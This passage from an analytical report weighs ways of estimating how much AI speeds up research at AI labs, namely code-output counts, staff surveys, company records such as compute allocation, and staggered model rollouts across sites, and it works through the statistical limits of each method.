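The estimated research speed-up depends much more on whether a line of code is still worth as much as before. In METR's early 2025 trial, ten developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code (95% interval) on tasks where they could use AI as on tasks where they couldn't. Dividing the eightfold increase in code by Kwa's central figure of 1.83 reduces it to 4.4-fold, and the research speed-up to 2.1. People also write barely useful code because AI makes it easy. Kwa's overall estimate of the speed-up is about 2.5, counting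 only the help from coding agents.

Others at METR disagree. Nate Rush, who worked on the early trial, thinks a twofold speed-up is plausible but wouldn't infer so much from a single measure. Rush argues that if AI's code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and about half of it is nearly worthless, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold than eightfold. Kwa's simplest formula then gives a speed-up of about 1.6 times. A lab could settle part of the disagreement by checking how much code its agents could delete without changing what the programs do.

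Code counts also mismeasure spillovers, even when they cover the whole company. If Ana uses the data loader that Ben's agent wrote, she doesn't have to write one, so a helpful spillover lowers her count. A duplicate function raises the company's total even though it wastes two days of her time.

### Surveys and records

Labs have also surveyed their staff, but METR's May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report shows that such surveys may establish little. Besides problems with the sample and the questions, METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one, which can noticeably change the result of a small survey. The report's argument also left out the possibility that AI might speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own evaluations, and would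 probably have disagreed based on the report alone. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence.

Even if a company asks the same question every year, the errors in people's answers may change from year to year. In METR's survey, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. They gave both estimates in 2026, so the 2025 estimate relied on memory.

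Ordinary company records could narrow the alternative explanations. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposed 14 metrics from the research organization GovAI that companies could track, and recommended using them together because none is reliable alone. Five are particularly relevant to a whole-lab estimate.

| Metric | What it could help to settle | Effort for the company |
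|---|---|---|
| Number of researchers | How much of the extra progress could come from hiring | Fairly low |
| Distribution of compute | Whether experiments received more machines, as Tadepalli suspects | Fairly low |
| Capital share of research spending | Whether money is moving from salaries to machines | Fairly low |
| How researchers spend their time | Kwa's assumptions about coding, and the burden of reviewing | Somewhat higher |
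| Randomized trials comparing people and AI | How capable AI is at particular research tasks | Much higher |

These records would improve guesses about what the lab would have achieved without AI, but none of them would reveal the answer. For example, if compute for experiments had only grown at its usual rate, Tadepalli's explanation would fail. The records may be harder to share than to collect. Partway through METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it split its compute between capabilities and safety. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report some figures to governments confidentially, perhaps as industry-wide totals.

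### Rolling out AI to whole labs or sites in stages

A company could get a simultaneous comparison group by introducing AI at different sites on different dates. If it chose the order at random, sites still waiting would show what the others would have done without the new system. No frontier lab could realistically remove AI from half of its sites, but every lab regularly introduces new models to its own staff. Anthropic's chart of its code output marks the date employees got access to Claude Mythos Preview separately from the model's release date. A lab could give such a model to some sites two months before the rest.

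This would measure the gain from a newer model, including spillovers within a site, but sites that share a codebase would still affect each other. In the earlier example, moving the whole lab from an old model to a new one added 25 units per researcher, 15 through their own access and 10 through colleagues. Suppose there are two sites, and 80% of the spillover a researcher receives comes from their own site. Researchers at the site with the new model then gain 23 units (15 plus 8) and those at the waiting site gain 2, so the measured difference is 21. This is much closer to the full 25 than the 15 measured by switching individuals.

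Precision is the bigger problem. In the earlier example, with four sites of 50 people, comparing two sites with the other two had a standard error of about 17, nearly as large as the effect. Adjusting for each site's past output would help, but people in London and San Francisco may do such different work that one canceled project could outweigh the difference. A randomization test on four sites has only 24 possible orders, so its *p*-value can't fall below about 4%, or 17% with three sites.

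The analysts would also have to choose comparison sites carefully. Suppose the new model adds 15 units of output at once and another 2.5 a month for four months as people build tools with it. When the second site gets the model, its output jumps by 15 in the first month, but output at the first site is still rising by 2.5. Using the first site as the comparison would make the jump look like 12.5. Comparing each site only with those still waiting for the model avoids this problem, but leaves no comparison for the last site. A two-month delay between sites is also too short to capture most of what the tools will eventually add.

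Staggering the dates on which companies get new models would keep the codebases separate and allow bigger differences in AI use. But there are only a handful of frontier labs, and none would accept a random draw that could give its rivals a better model first. The dates on which labs adopt new models aren't random, because a lab that is making rapid progress for other reasons also gets better models sooner. In a comparison between companies, some of the progress that led to the better models would then look like an effect of using them.
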